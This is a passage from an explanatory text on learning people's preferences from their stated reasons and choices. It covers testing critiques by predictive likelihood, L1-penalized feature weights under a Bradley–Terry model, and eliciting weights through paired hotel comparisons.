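| A combination of all 12 text features that best predicted people's perceptions of it | 0.33 |
| Other people's perceptions of the model that wrote the answer | 0.85 |

The agreement between priorities and scores improved as the measure came closer to what people perceived, which supports the measurement explanation. To check that people weren't just favouring models that were good at everything, Chen and colleagues paired each priority with people's perceptions of a different attribute, and the effect disappeared. But the measure closest to perception is an average over many people, which makes it more reliable than the others, and models with a good reputation for one attribute usually had a good reputation for the rest. They conclude that the result depends on how researchers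 measure an attribute, not that people have perfect insight.

Morris and colleagues' results fit this account. Their participants saw the attributes in a table, so "size" meant the same thing to the person and the program, and the weights they reported were accurate. Readers of language-model answers each had to judge what counted as factual.

When a stated reason doesn't help predict someone's choices, the reason may be wrong or the feature may measure it badly, and each problem needs a different remedy. Suppose a hotel site measures quietness by distance from the nearest main road. A guest says that quiet matters, but this distance doesn't help predict their bookings. The site could ask the guest which of several familiar hotels are quiet. If the answers don't match the distances, the site should measure noise differently. If they do match and the guest still doesn't favour the quiet hotels,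 noise probably matters less than the guest said. Without this check, the site may discard a correct reason because it measured quietness badly.

### Testing a critique before relying on it

The most useful check is whether a critique helps predict later choices. The learner can keep two models, one with the new feature and one without, and have both predict each choice before the person makes it. Suppose the model with the feature typically gives the option the person picks a probability of 75%, and the other gives it 65%. After 20 choices, the person's picks are about 17 times as probable under the model with the feature ((0.75/0.65)²⁰). After six, they are only 2.4 times as probable, so the learner should not accept or reject the reason yet.

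This check works only if the options differ in the new feature, so choices among summer trips can't test a preference for indoor visits in winter. It also can't detect a feature that merely stands in for the real reason in the options seen so far, or a preference that the question itself created, because in both cases the feature predicts the choices correctly.

A gentler alternative is to keep every critique but let its weight fall to zero. The coactive update can give an irrelevant feature a weight by accident. To prevent this, the learner can choose the weights that minimize

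−Σ log P(choice) + λ Σ |wᵢ|,

where P comes from the Bradley–Terry model and λ sets the price of using a feature. For a feature f to get a weight other than zero, the evidence for it has to exceed that price:

|Σ (1 − P(choice)) × Δ_f| > λ.

Here Δ_f is the feature's value for the chosen option minus its value for the rejected one, and P(choice) is the probability that the best model without the feature gives to the person's choice. If that model gives both hotels a probability of 50%, each choice of a quiet hotel over a noisy one adds 0.5. With λ = 1, it takes three such choices for quietness to count. A choice to which the model already gave a probability of 90% would add only 0.1.

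As a result, the method can discard a true reason when another feature already accounts for the choices. In the earlier hotel example, the Park is quiet and five kilometres further out than the Station, at the same price. A weight of 0.4 on distance gives the Park the same lead as a weight of 2 on quietness, so the penalty favours distance. If the learner measured distance in tens of kilometres, the weight on distance would have to be 4, and the penalty would favour quietness. Putting all features on a common scale makes the result less arbitrary, but it doesn't show which feature the guest cares about.

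A weight of zero can also mean that the learner has had no chance to test the feature. One remark about winter would not be enough to overcome the penalty, and the summer trips would add no evidence. The learner should therefore keep computing the feature, so that it doesn't have to ask again when winter comes, and record how often the feature has differed between the options.

The system can get the missing evidence sooner by asking the student to compare two concrete options. To separate "apartment" from "unfurnished", it can offer an unfurnished studio and a furnished apartment with the same rent and walk to the university. Such comparisons can also show how much a reason matters. If the weight on price is −0.5 for every ten dollars, a guest who prefers a quiet hotel at $120 to a similar noisy one at $100 has a weight on quietness above 1. If the guest would pay $160 for the quiet hotel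 but not $200, the weight is between 3 and 5.

Comparing two hotels that differ only in noise and price draws the guest's attention to noise, so they may give it more weight than in an ordinary search. Someone who has just said "it's quiet" may also pick the quiet hotel to be consistent. The learner can reduce both effects by asking later, mixing the pair with other questions and varying which option comes first. The best evidence is what the guest books when nobody has mentioned noise.

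None of these checks can find a reason that the person never gave, so the learner still has to look for omissions separately.

A hotel booking site could test whether asking for reasons changes what people want by asking only a random half of its guests, then comparing how satisfied the two groups are with their hotels. Guests who had explained their choices might be less satisfied, even if their bookings were easier to predict. The comparison would measure the average effect of asking, but it couldn't show which guests had convinced themselves that they wanted a pool.
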